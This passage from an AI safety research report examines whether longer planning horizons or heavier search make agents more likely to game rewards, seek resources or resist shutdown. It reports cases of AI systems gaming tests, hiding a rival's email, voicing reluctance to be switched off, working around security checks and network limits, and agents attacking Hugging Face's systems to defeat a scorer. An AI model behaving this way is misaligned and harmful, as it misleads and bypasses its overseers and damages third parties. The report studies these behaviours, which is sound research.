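| Discount factor | Rough horizon | ALFWorld | WebShop | AndroidWorld | OSWorld |
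|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 12.4 | 10.1 | 13.2 | 11.8 |
| 0.7 | 3 steps | 17.3 | 15.4 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 22.5 | 19.8 | 22.7 | 21.3 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 31.8 | 27.6 | 30.9 | 29.4 |
| 1.0 | no discounting | 43.9 | 38.7 | 44.8 | 42.6 |

In every environment, the agents took more than three times as many steps with a discount factor (γ) of 1 as with one of 0.5, and about two-thirds of the increase came between 0.9 and 1. Hua and colleagues found that very high discount factors led agents to collect redundant information that interfered with their decisions, and they chose 0.9 for their main experiments.

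At low γ, delay reduced the value of success, so the number guessers became quicker and these agents explored less. But exploration is also a kind of investment. Opening an unfamiliar menu doesn't complete the task, though it may help several steps later, much like the acquisition in the worked example, which earned a return only after three steps.

The experiment doesn't isolate the horizon, however, because γ also affects the reward for exploring. At each step, that reward is the larger of the estimated usefulness of the agent's current memory and γ² times the estimated usefulness of that memory with the newly visited state added. A new observation therefore raises the reward only if it makes the memory more than 1/γ² times as useful. This threshold is 4 at γ = 0.5, about 1.23 at γ = 0.9, and 1 at γ = 1, where any improvement is enough. This may explain much of the jump in steps near γ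 = 1.

The additional steps include more search, since an agent that tries several menus before choosing one compares more options. Raising γ therefore increased search effort along with the horizon. If the agents had begun acquiring unneeded permissions at high γ, the experiment couldn't have shown whether this was because they valued the future more or because they had looked at more of the phone.

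Step counts measure how long an agent stays active, but a long run may involve only harmless exploration. To learn whether a longer horizon leads language-model agents to acquire resources, researchers would need to record what the agents obtained, such as accounts, money or permissions, and whether the task required it. Neither *GEM* nor *Learning to Explore* reports this.

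## Experiments that change search effort

In the discount-factor experiments, agents with a longer horizon also searched more. Other experiments change search effort without adjusting the horizon. Some give a language model more reasoning tokens before it answers, and others draw more candidate actions and use a scorer to select one. Reasoning tokens are easy to vary because many models have a setting for them, but the results are harder to interpret.

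### Reasoning effort and reward hacking

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a language model can score well by doing something its users don't want. They call this "specification gaming", which means the same as "reward hacking" in this report.

| Setting | What counts as reward hacking |
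|---|---|
| Customer service | Sending the feedback link to friendly customers more often than to hostile ones |
| Data entry | Inventing a summary for an article whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Easy coding problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
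| Hard coding problems | The same, on harder problems |
| Multiple choice, known score | Giving a wrong answer because the grader is said to prefer it |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action because it is said to earn a high reward |

The email setting comes closest to shutdown avoidance, because the model hides information that might lead the user to replace it. The researchers subtracted how often the model hid a similar email about the user's Slack assistant, to control for a general habit of ignoring such suggestions.

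Six models each ran at low and high reasoning effort, which meant 2,480 and 16,000 reasoning tokens for two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the built-in effort levels for o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Averaged over the eight settings, all six models hacked more at high effort, and OpenAI's models showed the largest effect. The error bars overlapped for three of the six. If effort made no difference, all six rates would have a 1 in 64 chance of rising, but that figure overstates the evidence because the models faced the same tasks and some share a developer.

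The effect often reversed in individual settings, and every model had at least one where it hacked less at high effort. In the sales setting, the Claude models hacked less with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hacked more. Both Claude models had their highest or joint-highest hacking rate with no reasoning at all. A little reasoning reduced their hacking, and a lot of reasoning partly reversed that reduction.

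Training for reasoning had a larger effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models with versions that developers had further trained to reason, mainly with reinforcement learning. The reasoning version hacked more in every pair, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The average hacking rate rose by 301% on the coding and data-entry tasks and by 43% on the others, perhaps because much of the training used coding problems.

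These increases may not come from training alone. In three of the pairs, only the second model is a reasoning model, so search effort changed as well. In the fourth pair, both OLMo models reason before they answer, and the increase was the smallest, at 32%. But the first OLMo model had already learned from the written reasoning of two other models trained this way, so it may have picked up some of their hacking. Some of the untrained models also made too little progress on the data-entry task to have a chance to hack.

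Reinforcement learning can make exploits a larger share of what a model proposes, as it did for one model in the Countdown-Code experiment. If that happened here, limiting reasoning effort afterwards would undo only part of the increase.

### What models say about being switched off

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models questions such as how they would feel if their developers had built a better assistant and decided to unplug them. The models could answer that they were okay with this or not. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, up to a budget of 16,384 tokens, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at about 71% to 72% for DeepSeek R1.

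Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference about its own survival. With the largest reasoning budget, it often described a reluctance to stop, while questioning whether this preference was real or simulated. Gema and colleagues chose this test from a set of 15 safety tests because it showed a clear pattern, while most of the 15 showed flat or noisy trends. Across that many tests and several models, a few clear trends could appear by chance, so the result needs replication before it can support a general claim about search.

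A questionnaire can show that a model's answers depend on how long it reasons, which matters to anyone who tests safety only with short reasoning. But a questionnaire can't show that the model would act to avoid shutdown, because the model can't prevent the shutdown and gives up nothing by objecting to it. Thornley's First Theorem connects a preference about shutdown to action, but only for an agent that has a stable preference. If the answer changes with the token budget, it is unclear which answer, if either, expresses the preference that would guide the model's actions.

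Testing whether a model's advice is consistent avoids some of this difficulty. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) showed models the benchmark scores of a deployed AI system and a slightly better replacement. They asked each model for a recommendation twice, first telling it that it was the deployed system and then that it was the replacement. They counted how often the model recommended keeping the deployed system in the first role but replacing it in the second. A model that answered at random would do this 25% of the time.

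On this measure, more reasoning reduced self-preservation. The rate for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 69.8% at low effort to 54.8% at medium and 37.9% at high. For Qwen3-8B, switching reasoning on reduced it from 85.6% to 41.6%. Each comparison uses a single model, so training can't explain the difference.

The models may have noticed that they were being tested. When the researchers told a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was in an evaluation, its rate dropped from 33.2% to 19.7%, while the rate for the version without reasoning hardly changed. However, the 33.2% figure had a standard deviation of almost 15 points between runs, so the drop could be noise. A low rate is also not always reassuring, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 3.5%, but in a second test agreed to be replaced by almost any competitor, including some with worse scores.

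The two studies used different models and measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they give no reason to expect more reasoning to generally make a model more or less attached to its own operation. Neither study measured resource acquisition or varied how far ahead the models looked.

### What the extra reasoning does

A model that reasons for longer may compare more options or look further ahead, but it may also reconsider what its instructions require.

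In the sales setting, longer reasoning could make an exploit either more or less likely. The model is $45,000 short of its quota on the last day of the quarter, and its only valid sale is worth about $30,000. Another customer would pay $33,600, but only with a 21% discount, and the instructions say to avoid discounts over 10%. A model that reasons for longer might discover that adding this sale would reach the quota, but it might also reread the instructions and leave the sale out. When the researchers explicitly banned the invalid sales, exploit rates in this setting fell to nearly zero, so they depend heavily on how a model reads its instructions.

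Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues similarly argue that reasoning should make hacking less common if hacking is impulsive, because the model can reconsider, and more common if hacking takes planning. Their mixed results could mean that both effects occur, but they can't easily check because they could see few complete reasoning traces.

In the reasoning traces they could read, Gema and colleagues found that more tokens did not always mean better search. On logic puzzles, the shortest traces tended to work through the clues in order, while the longest often tested too many hypotheses and doubted correct deductions. In another test, they asked Claude Opus 4 to count two items after reading irrelevant mathematics. Its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. Researchers who use reasoning tokens to measure optimization would count this confusion as additional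 search.

The same problem affects experiments that count rounds of revision. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined those features. It measured reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates. The gap did not disappear as agents made more revisions, and in several cases the worst gaps grew. But each revision builds on an earlier one, so more revisions mean both more candidates and a longer sequence of changes.

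Zhao and colleagues also compared search methods, which comes closer to testing breadth. One method revises a single program repeatedly, while another, AIDE, branches into several versions and develops the most promising. Branching had no consistent effect across coding agents. AIDE gave the best hidden-test results with Codex but the largest gap with OpenCode, and Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points whichever method it used.

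The gap also includes honest failures, since an agent may be unable to make its features work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that lack of skill explains part of the gap. At the other extreme, one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

### Drawing more candidates

Best-of-N gives cleaner evidence about breadth, because researchers can change the number of candidates, N, while keeping the model and the scorer the same. Khalaf and colleagues used it to test their theorem that true quality can rise and then fall as N grows. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt with a small language model. They made the score accurate for most responses but reversed it for the highest-scoring few percent, where a higher score meant lower quality. As N grew, the score of the chosen response kept rising, while its true quality peaked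 and then declined.

A small faulty region is enough to cause this. If the score is wrong only in the top 5%, best-of-10 picks a response from that region 40% of the time, and best-of-50 does 92% of the time. In the experiment with a 5% region, a less aggressive selection rule produced responses with about 10% higher true quality than best-of-N once N reached about 50.

In a second experiment, the scoring errors arose from training. Khalaf and colleagues used a large scoring model to define true quality and trained much smaller models to imitate its preferences, in some cases with a quarter of the preference labels corrupted. They then used the small models to select among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Some of the small models produced the same rise and fall. Where a small model's scores were always at odds with true quality, the best policy was not to select.

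They propose selecting less sharply. Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and at very high λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. Suppose an exploit scores 1 and nine ordinary candidates each score 0.8. Ordinary best-of-10 always picks the exploit. Soft selection picks it 86% of the time at λ = 20 and 23% of the time at λ = 5. The lower setting also loses some quality because it makes less use of the score's correct information.

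Khalaf and colleagues developed an algorithm, HedgeTune, to choose λ or N. It uses a sample of responses whose scores and true quality are known to find the point where stronger selection stops improving average quality. Designers need the true quality only once, so they could get it from a slow or expensive judge. But the sample has to contain the exploit. If one response in 100,000 is an exploit, a sample of 12,600 has an 88% chance of containing none.

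*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate, from the scores alone, the risk of drawing too many candidates. The method is designed for cases where the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, so it may not help when an exploit scores like an excellent answer.

### More candidates with a fixed horizon

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of candidate movements while keeping fixed how far ahead each one was scored. At each decision, a simulated robot's policy proposed between 1 and 75 short movements. A simulator predicted the next five control steps of each movement and scored them for safety and progress. The robot carried out the highest-scoring movement and then chose again. The researchers introduced errors only into the scoring,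 for example by adding about 10 cm of noise to the predicted positions of objects.

| Candidates and scoring, over all 60 tasks | Completed safely | Episodes with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, accurate scoring | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| 75 candidates, faulty scoring | 47.0% | 9.1% |

When the scoring was faulty, more search still helped on average, but most of its safety benefit disappeared. In some tasks it did harm. In one group of human-safety tasks, raising N from 30 to 75 reduced safe completion from 82% to 70% and increased violations from 10% to 18%. The researchers selected this group because it showed the effect, and the rise in violations is only four episodes out of 50.

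A comparison on saved decisions gives stronger evidence. The researchers stored all 75 candidates at each decision, then applied a rule that discarded those the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe and picked the best of the rest. The rule picked an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when only the first 5 candidates were available, and in 161 when all 75 were. The situations and scoring errors were identical, so only the additional candidates can explain the increase.

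Looking only five steps ahead therefore did not stop heavier search from exploiting errors in the score, just as shortening the horizon did not prevent the single-step exploit in the worked example. The robot was not fully myopic, though, because the score rewarded moving towards an object it would need later. The tasks also contained nothing to acquire beyond the required objects.

Results for language-model agents were more reassuring, but covered a smaller range of N. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model propose 4 or 8 actions at each turn of a computer task and a more capable model choose one. The smaller of the two proposing models they tested passed 207 of 356 attempts with 8 candidates and the best selector, compared with 169 without selection.

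An AI judge found reward hacking in only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts. The rate among successful attempts was 0.9% without selection and 0.7% with it, and it did not grow with the number of candidates, N. The judge found 4 hacks in the 712 total attempts without selection and 4 in the 1,424 total attempts with N = 8. If each hack depended on one action and the selector always preferred that action, choosing among 8 candidates could have raised the rate almost eightfold, to about 64 hacks in those 1,424 attempts.

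The selector probably explains much of the difference between these results. Bhandari and colleagues instructed it to choose the action most likely to make genuine progress on the task, so it could reject a shortcut it recognised. But in one task, it repeatedly chose actions that led the agent to the benchmark's public code, where the agent read the reference solution. The selector could also consider consequences at any distance, so the experiment tests light search with an uncontrolled horizon. Larger values of N, or a selector no more capable than the proposing model, might change the result.

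### A factorial test

To separate the two dimensions, an experiment would have to use a factorial design, combining each of several horizons with each of several amounts of search. The language model, prompt and simulated job would stay the same throughout. As in the worked example, the agent could do its work, acquire a resource that is useful later or exploit its meter.

At each decision, the model would write 100 plans of 20 steps each, using a fixed number of reasoning tokens per plan. The simulator would run every plan, and the scorer would add up the reward from the first H steps only. The agent would carry out the highest-scoring of the first N plans. H sets the objective horizon and N sets the search breadth, while plan length stays the same.

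Researchers could draw the plans once and reuse them for every combination, as Khattar and colleagues did with their saved candidates, so that differences between combinations would not depend on which plans the model happened to write. The prompt shouldn't mention H, because the model might write different plans if it knew which steps counted. The scorer should be a simple sum of simulated rewards, since a language model asked to judge five steps might still favour a plan that looks useful after those steps.

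With the assumptions of the worked example, 5% of plans contain the acquisition and 0.1% contain the exploit. If no plan contains both, best-of-N should give these results:

| What the agent does | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquires the resource, H = 5 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Acquires the resource, H = 20 | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Uses the exploit, H = 5 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| Uses the exploit, H = 20 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.06% |

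With one candidate, there is nothing to select, so the horizon makes no difference. More search makes acquisition rarer at the short horizon and nearly certain at the long one. At H = 5, the exploit keeps becoming more common as N grows. At H = 20, it becomes slightly more common at first and then almost disappears, because the agent chooses acquisition, which scores higher, whenever both are among the candidates. Researchers would therefore also need to test a version without the resource to find out whether a long-horizon agent uses the exploit when acquisition is unavailable.

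If acquisition rose with N even at H = 5, the resource might become useful sooner than the researchers intended, or the model might be including it in plans that were better for other reasons. The model might also collect things whether or not they help, which researchers could help test by adding a useless item that is equally easy to collect.

A hundred decisions per combination would easily distinguish a 5% rate from a 40% rate. An exploit with a 1% rate would appear about once in a hundred decisions, so measuring its rate would take thousands of decisions.

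Existing environments could be adapted for this test. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) places language models in gridworlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Leading models earned high visible reward but did poorly on the hidden objective, without any training on the task. Gridworld results might not carry over to ordinary work, however. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews studies on reward hacking and concludes that models can clearly behave this way, and that the main uncertainty is whether they would do so under naturalistic conditions.

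The factorial test would also apply most directly to agents whose search runs outside the model, where engineers can set both N and H. When a model compares options within its own reasoning, engineers can give it more or fewer tokens but cannot set how far ahead it counts consequences.

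## How deep and how wide language models plan

Researchers can try to measure how far ahead a language model looks by reading the reasoning it writes. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, the most detailed attempt so far, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play a board game and reconstructed the moves each model considered before choosing one.

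### From reasoning traces to search trees

The models played a game on a grid of 4 rows and 9 columns, in which players take turns placing a piece on any empty square and the first to get four in a line wins. Models have probably seen far less of this game than of chess or Go, so they are less likely to play it from memory. The tournament had 27 entrants, with some models entered at two reasoning settings. Each pair of entrants played four games, for a total of 1,404. The analysis covers 9,696 traces from the 14 entrants whose complete reasoning was available.

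GPT-5 acted as a judge and turned each trace into a tree:

1. It listed every square the model proposed for its own next move. These moves are at depth 1, and their number is the search breadth.
2. Under each of them, it listed the opponent's replies that the model considered, at depth 2.
3. Under each reply, it listed the model's planned answers, at depth 3, and so on.

Suppose a model writes that if it plays in the centre, its opponent must block on the left or the right, and that it could instead play in the corner. The search tree for this reasoning has a breadth of 2 and a maximum depth of 2.

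The judge had to leave out squares that a model mentioned only to describe the board. A simple program that collected every coordinate found 18.1 per trace, while a human annotator marked 6.3 moves that the model was considering. On 140 traces set aside for checking, the judge agreed with the annotator about maximum depth in 98.6%, about breadth in 87.9% and about the whole tree in 75.0%. When the trees differed, the median difference was one move. Errors of this size are unlikely to explain the main results.

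### Breadth, depth and winning

The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 moves, counting moves by both sides. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.00, which means never considering a reply, to 3.48. Earlier research estimated that human players plan 4 to 6 moves ahead in the same game. The comparison is rough because that research inferred human depth from the moves people chose, whereas Chen and colleagues measured the models' depth from the text of their traces.

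Models that searched more tended to win more. In a regression of win rate on search breadth and depth, breadth had a coefficient of 0.075 (p = 0.0025) and depth had a coefficient of -0.015 (p = 0.82), so among models of similar breadth, those that looked deeper did no better. The evidence that breadth matters is fairly strong. The evidence that depth doesn't matter is weaker because the analysis had only 14 entrants, and the broad searchers were usually also the deep ones, which makes the effect of depth alone hard to estimate.

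gpt-oss-120b built larger trees and won more games with high reasoning effort than with medium effort. The additional reasoning evidently helped, but this comparison can't separate the effects of breadth and depth.

### Whether the deeper moves affect the choice

A model may write down a long line of play and then ignore it. To find out, the researchers tested which rule best predicted each model's move from its tree. All the rules used a formula that scores a position by features such as three pieces in a line. The "myopic" rule scores the position immediately after each candidate move and ignores everything deeper. The "full-tree" rule scores the end of each line and works backwards, assuming that both sides choose their best moves. A third rule mixes the two:

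value = (1 - γ) × the position's own score + γ × the value of the best continuation

Here γ is the weight on deeper moves, not a discount on later reward.

Suppose move A leads to a position that scores 5, but the opponent's best reply reduces the score to -3. Move B leads to a position that scores 3, and the best reply reduces the score to 2. A player using the myopic rule picks A, and a player using the full-tree rule picks B. Under the mixed rule, A is worth 5 - 8γ and B is worth 3 - γ, so the player picks B only if γ is above about 0.29.

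The myopic rule fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 entrants with enough data. On turns where the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. In the mixed rule, the best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. With a more general scoring formula, γ was still zero for ten of them, but 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.21 and 0.44 for the two settings of gpt-oss-120b. At 0.44, a player would choose B in the example, so a few models may give deeper moves some weight.

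Chen and colleagues also deleted selected paragraphs from the traces of three models. They then gave each model the shortened trace as if it were its own reasoning and had it choose a move without reasoning further.

| What the edited trace left out | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The final decision and the largest discussion of a rejected move | 0.0% to 1.2% |
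| The final decision and all discussion of the chosen move | 32.0% to 60.2% |
| The same, but with paragraphs about the chosen move alone put back | 2.5% to 4.5% |
| The same, with paragraphs about the opponent's replies also put back | 2.1% to 3.7% |

The discussion of the chosen move clearly affected the decision, but restoring only its shallowest part brought back nearly all the original choices. However, a paragraph about the move alone may contain a verdict, such as that the move looks strong, which the model reached by looking deeper. Deleting the deeper analysis leaves that verdict in place. The test therefore shows that a model doesn't need the deeper text when it chooses, but not that the deeper text had no influence on the rest of the trace. The rule-fitting avoids this problem because it uses the models' original moves, though it depends on the scoring formula.

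The paper suggests that models might ignore their own lookahead because they cannot carry values back through a long text, or because their predictions become so unreliable with depth that ignoring them is sensible. Similarly, a shorter planning horizon works better when an agent has little data.

### What a trace reveals about the horizon

Counting the steps a model simulates in writing can overstate how far ahead it plans, because its choice may not depend on all of them. A model that writes out four moves but bases its decision only on the first has a measured lookahead depth of four, even though it acts like a player who looks one move ahead.

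*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives a more extreme case from tic-tac-toe. A model trained by reinforcement learning wrote explicit plans such as "if one player moves here, the other must block there", but got the board wrong. In another trace, it described a board with six empty squares as having only one, but still chose an optimal move. The model probably did not find that move by searching from the position it described.

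All the models in the four-in-a-row tournament were playing to win, so "myopic" describes how they used their search trees rather than their goal. The scoring formula rewards three in a line because it may later become four, so the score already includes some foresight. Models that gave more weight to their opponent's threats also won more often, and blocking a threat as soon as it appears has much the same effect as simulating the opponent's next move.

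Similarly, a model could seek administrator access without simulating any later steps, so a low measured depth would not show that it is a myopic agent. Four-in-a-row can't test this because the game has nothing to acquire and no shutdown to avoid. The tournament measured how well models released in 2024 and 2025 played one game. Newer models may make better use of what they write.

Traces can also understate how far ahead a model plans. Xu (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested how many planning steps models can carry out without writing them down, using graph path-finding tasks that required a set number of steps. Small models trained from scratch managed three steps, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five, and GPT-5.4 managed seven after seeing a few examples. Training could teach a strategy of at most five steps, but models could then extend it to eight. A model could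 therefore plan several steps ahead without showing it in its trace, at least on a puzzle this simple.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) looks for such hidden plans by predicting a model's later reasoning from its internal activations. In a model trained on the tasks in question, the correct token was among the top five predictions more than half the time for the next two steps. The paper concludes that foresight is generally limited, but it measures foresight about the text the model will write, not about the consequences of an action.

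### Later measurements in Go and chess

In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) extracted search trees from newer models, including Kimi-K2.5, that were solving Go problems about saving or capturing a group of stones. When Kimi-K2.5 had to find candidate moves itself, it looked hardly any further ahead on hard problems than on easy ones. Its maximum depth averaged 4.8 on easy problems and 4.9 on hard ones, while its accuracy fell from 27.8% to 4.4%. The depth figures appear to include a final judgement such as "win" or "lose", so its longest lines were probably about four moves long.

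The same experiment shows that breadth doesn't guarantee success either. The researchers ran two conventional search programs on the same problems with equal search budgets. One had no learned guidance, and the other was KataGo, a Go program that guides its search with a neural network.

| Easy problems, no candidates given | Maximum depth | Most branches at one point | Positions and judgements in the tree | Solved |
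|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 25 | 27.8% |
| Unguided search | 4.8 | 47 | 7,800 | 5% |
| KataGo | not reported | not reported | not reported | 49% |

Unguided search reached the same depth as Kimi-K2.5 and considered far more branches, but solved far fewer problems. Bai and colleagues conclude that width and depth matter less than whether the effort goes to the right move. This qualifies the four-in-a-row result. Considering more candidates helps if a good one is likely to be among them and the model can recognise it.

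*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks how search changes in small chess models during reinforcement learning. The models solved puzzles and received a reward only if every move in the solution was right, so training credited the first move with a success that came several moves later. In the two models whose traces the paper compares, training widened the search, while its maximum depth stayed roughly flat. The proposed moves improved, but the models still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

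A long optimization horizon therefore did not produce deeper lookahead in these models. One possible reason is that they first learned to reason from synthetic traces, which may have trained them to look ahead only to a limited depth.

### Agents with an explicit search procedure

When the search runs outside the model, engineers can ensure that its results affect the choice of action. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes an early agent of this kind for websites. GPT-4o proposes several actions from the current page, and the program tries them out. GPT-4o then scores each resulting page 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on the way to completing it and 0 if it is a failure, and the program averages 20 such scores per page. The program continues from the most promising page it has found, going back to an earlier one if necessary. After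 examining at most 20 pages, it takes the route to the page with the highest score, so a good result three clicks away can determine the first click.

On 200 tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of simulated shopping, classified-ad and forum sites, search raised the success rate from 24.5% to 37.0%. When the program used the true outcome instead of GPT-4o's judgement, the rate was 43.5%, so GPT-4o's errors limited the gain from search.

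The researchers also varied depth and branching (the number of actions tried from each page). *Branch-and-Browse* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison with a different agent on WebArena, a related benchmark. The VisualWebArena column below comes from the earlier study, and the WebArena column comes from *Branch-and-Browse*.

| Depth | Branches per page | VisualWebArena | WebArena |
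|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1 | 24.5% | 23.9% |
| 1 | 3 | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| 1 | 5 | 32.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 31.5% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 5 | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 3 | 5 | 35.5% | 34.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 37.0% | 35.8% |

More branches and more depth both helped while the trees were small. At depth 1, going from 3 branches to 5 added about 6 percentage points in each study. With 3 branches, going from depth 1 to depth 2 added about 5.5 points.

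But these changes also increased the amount of search. With 3 branches, a tree of depth 1 contains 3 new pages and a tree of depth 2 contains 12. With 5 branches, a full tree of depth 2 contains 30, more than Koh and colleagues' limit of 20. So only the last three rows vary depth while keeping the amount of search roughly constant. Over those rows, the VisualWebArena rate rose by 2 points, or four tasks out of 200, which could easily be chance.

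The objective horizon stayed the same throughout. Even at depth 1, GPT-4o judged whether a page was on the way to completing the whole task. The experiments therefore compared depth and breadth as means to a fixed goal, and did not test an agent whose objective extends only to the next click.

A theoretical result explains why some depth is hard to replace with breadth. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent choosing by a step-by-step score can do arbitrarily badly over a long task, and that even one step of lookahead improves the worst case. They also find that following several sequences of actions at once reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose ten useless first actions score higher than the right one. An agent that keeps only the ten best-scoring actions will discard the right one, but looking one step further may reveal that those ten are useless.

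Adding a search procedure doesn't always help. In *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025), an agent that already compared several actions at each step solved 54.8% of 155 web tasks. Adding a basic tree search lowered this to 51.6%. Better rules for choosing actions and returning to earlier pages then raised it to 60.0%. On the full set of 812 tasks, the finished agent's success rate rose from 24.4% with a budget of 5 steps to 54.6% with 20. But the budget covered the entire task, so raising it also let the agent finish tasks that needed more steps.

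These web agents also differ from a chess program in that they search by acting. A chess program can simulate a capture without changing the board, but an agent that clicks "buy" to see what happens has placed an order. Koh and colleagues suggest blocking actions that a classifier predicts will be irreversible. The agent built by Dihan and colleagues flags risky buttons before it clicks them, then checks the network traffic to see whether the click changed stored data. If it did, the agent stops trying to return to earlier pages and starts a new search tree from the current one. About 37% of the flagged actions changed stored data.

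Heavier search could lead an agent like this to acquire resources even if its objective gives it no reason to keep them. If it accepts a permission just to see the next page, it holds that permission whether or not it chooses that branch.

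## What incidents with real agents show

In three incidents reported in 2026, agents gained or tried to gain unauthorised access. They were working on real computer systems, often for hours or days, so the incidents show behaviour that small experiments can't. But the incidents weren't experiments designed to compare planning horizons or amounts of search.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which a limited number of staff used internally. In one evaluation, its task was to find ways to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which were to post results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. To do so, it had to get past its network restrictions. Earlier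 models had given up at this point, but this one searched for about an hour, found a way around the restrictions and posted the result.

The model gained only enough outside access to publish, which was part of the task as the benchmark described it. In another case, it found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and tried to retrieve them. When a security check blocked it, it worked around the check and reported this to the user, which an agent with a hidden long-term plan would have had reason not to do.

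The earlier models faced the same obstacle and stopped, which suggests that the newer model's persistence explains the different outcome. But the newer model may also have been better at finding weaknesses. "Long-horizon" in OpenAI's title refers to how long the model works, not how far into the future its objective includes reward. A model can run for a week while choosing each action only to reach the next small subgoal.

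OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. Some violations may therefore come from simply forgetting a rule rather than weighing it against a distant reward. OpenAI paused access to the model and restored it after adding new safeguards.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for several days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged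 over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also obtained administrator-level access to a cluster of the company's computers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories.

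The agents worked out how to compute the flag for any task within four hours, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. Submitting the computed flag would have earned a perfect score. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check their transcripts to verify that they had used the specified weakness. They therefore spent days looking for ways to defeat this check, which OpenAI did not have, and many attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

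METR used AI agents to classify the motives expressed by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
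| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. METR concludes that the attack was mainly about the scorer, while OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions. On both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the evaluation. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, similarly said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do (Fortune, 2026).

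The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials come closest to power-seeking, because such access has many uses. Their aim was usually to help the group beat the scorer.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some agents looked beyond their own task, but only as far as the tasks of other agents. Several set up scripts that would run after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped, and would report how the scorer worked. One noted that it would never see the result. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs. An agent that optimized only its own score would have had no reason to do either.

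METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers. This may have come from training, since OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate. Many volunteers also had little to lose, because they believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing.

These agents accepted being stopped, the opposite of shutdown avoidance. One with a large budget left hesitated because stopping would forfeit its chance of finishing the task, but it agreed after concluding that this chance was probably close to zero anyway. Continued operation seems to have mattered to it as a means of finishing the task, much as a charged battery matters to the cleaning robot.

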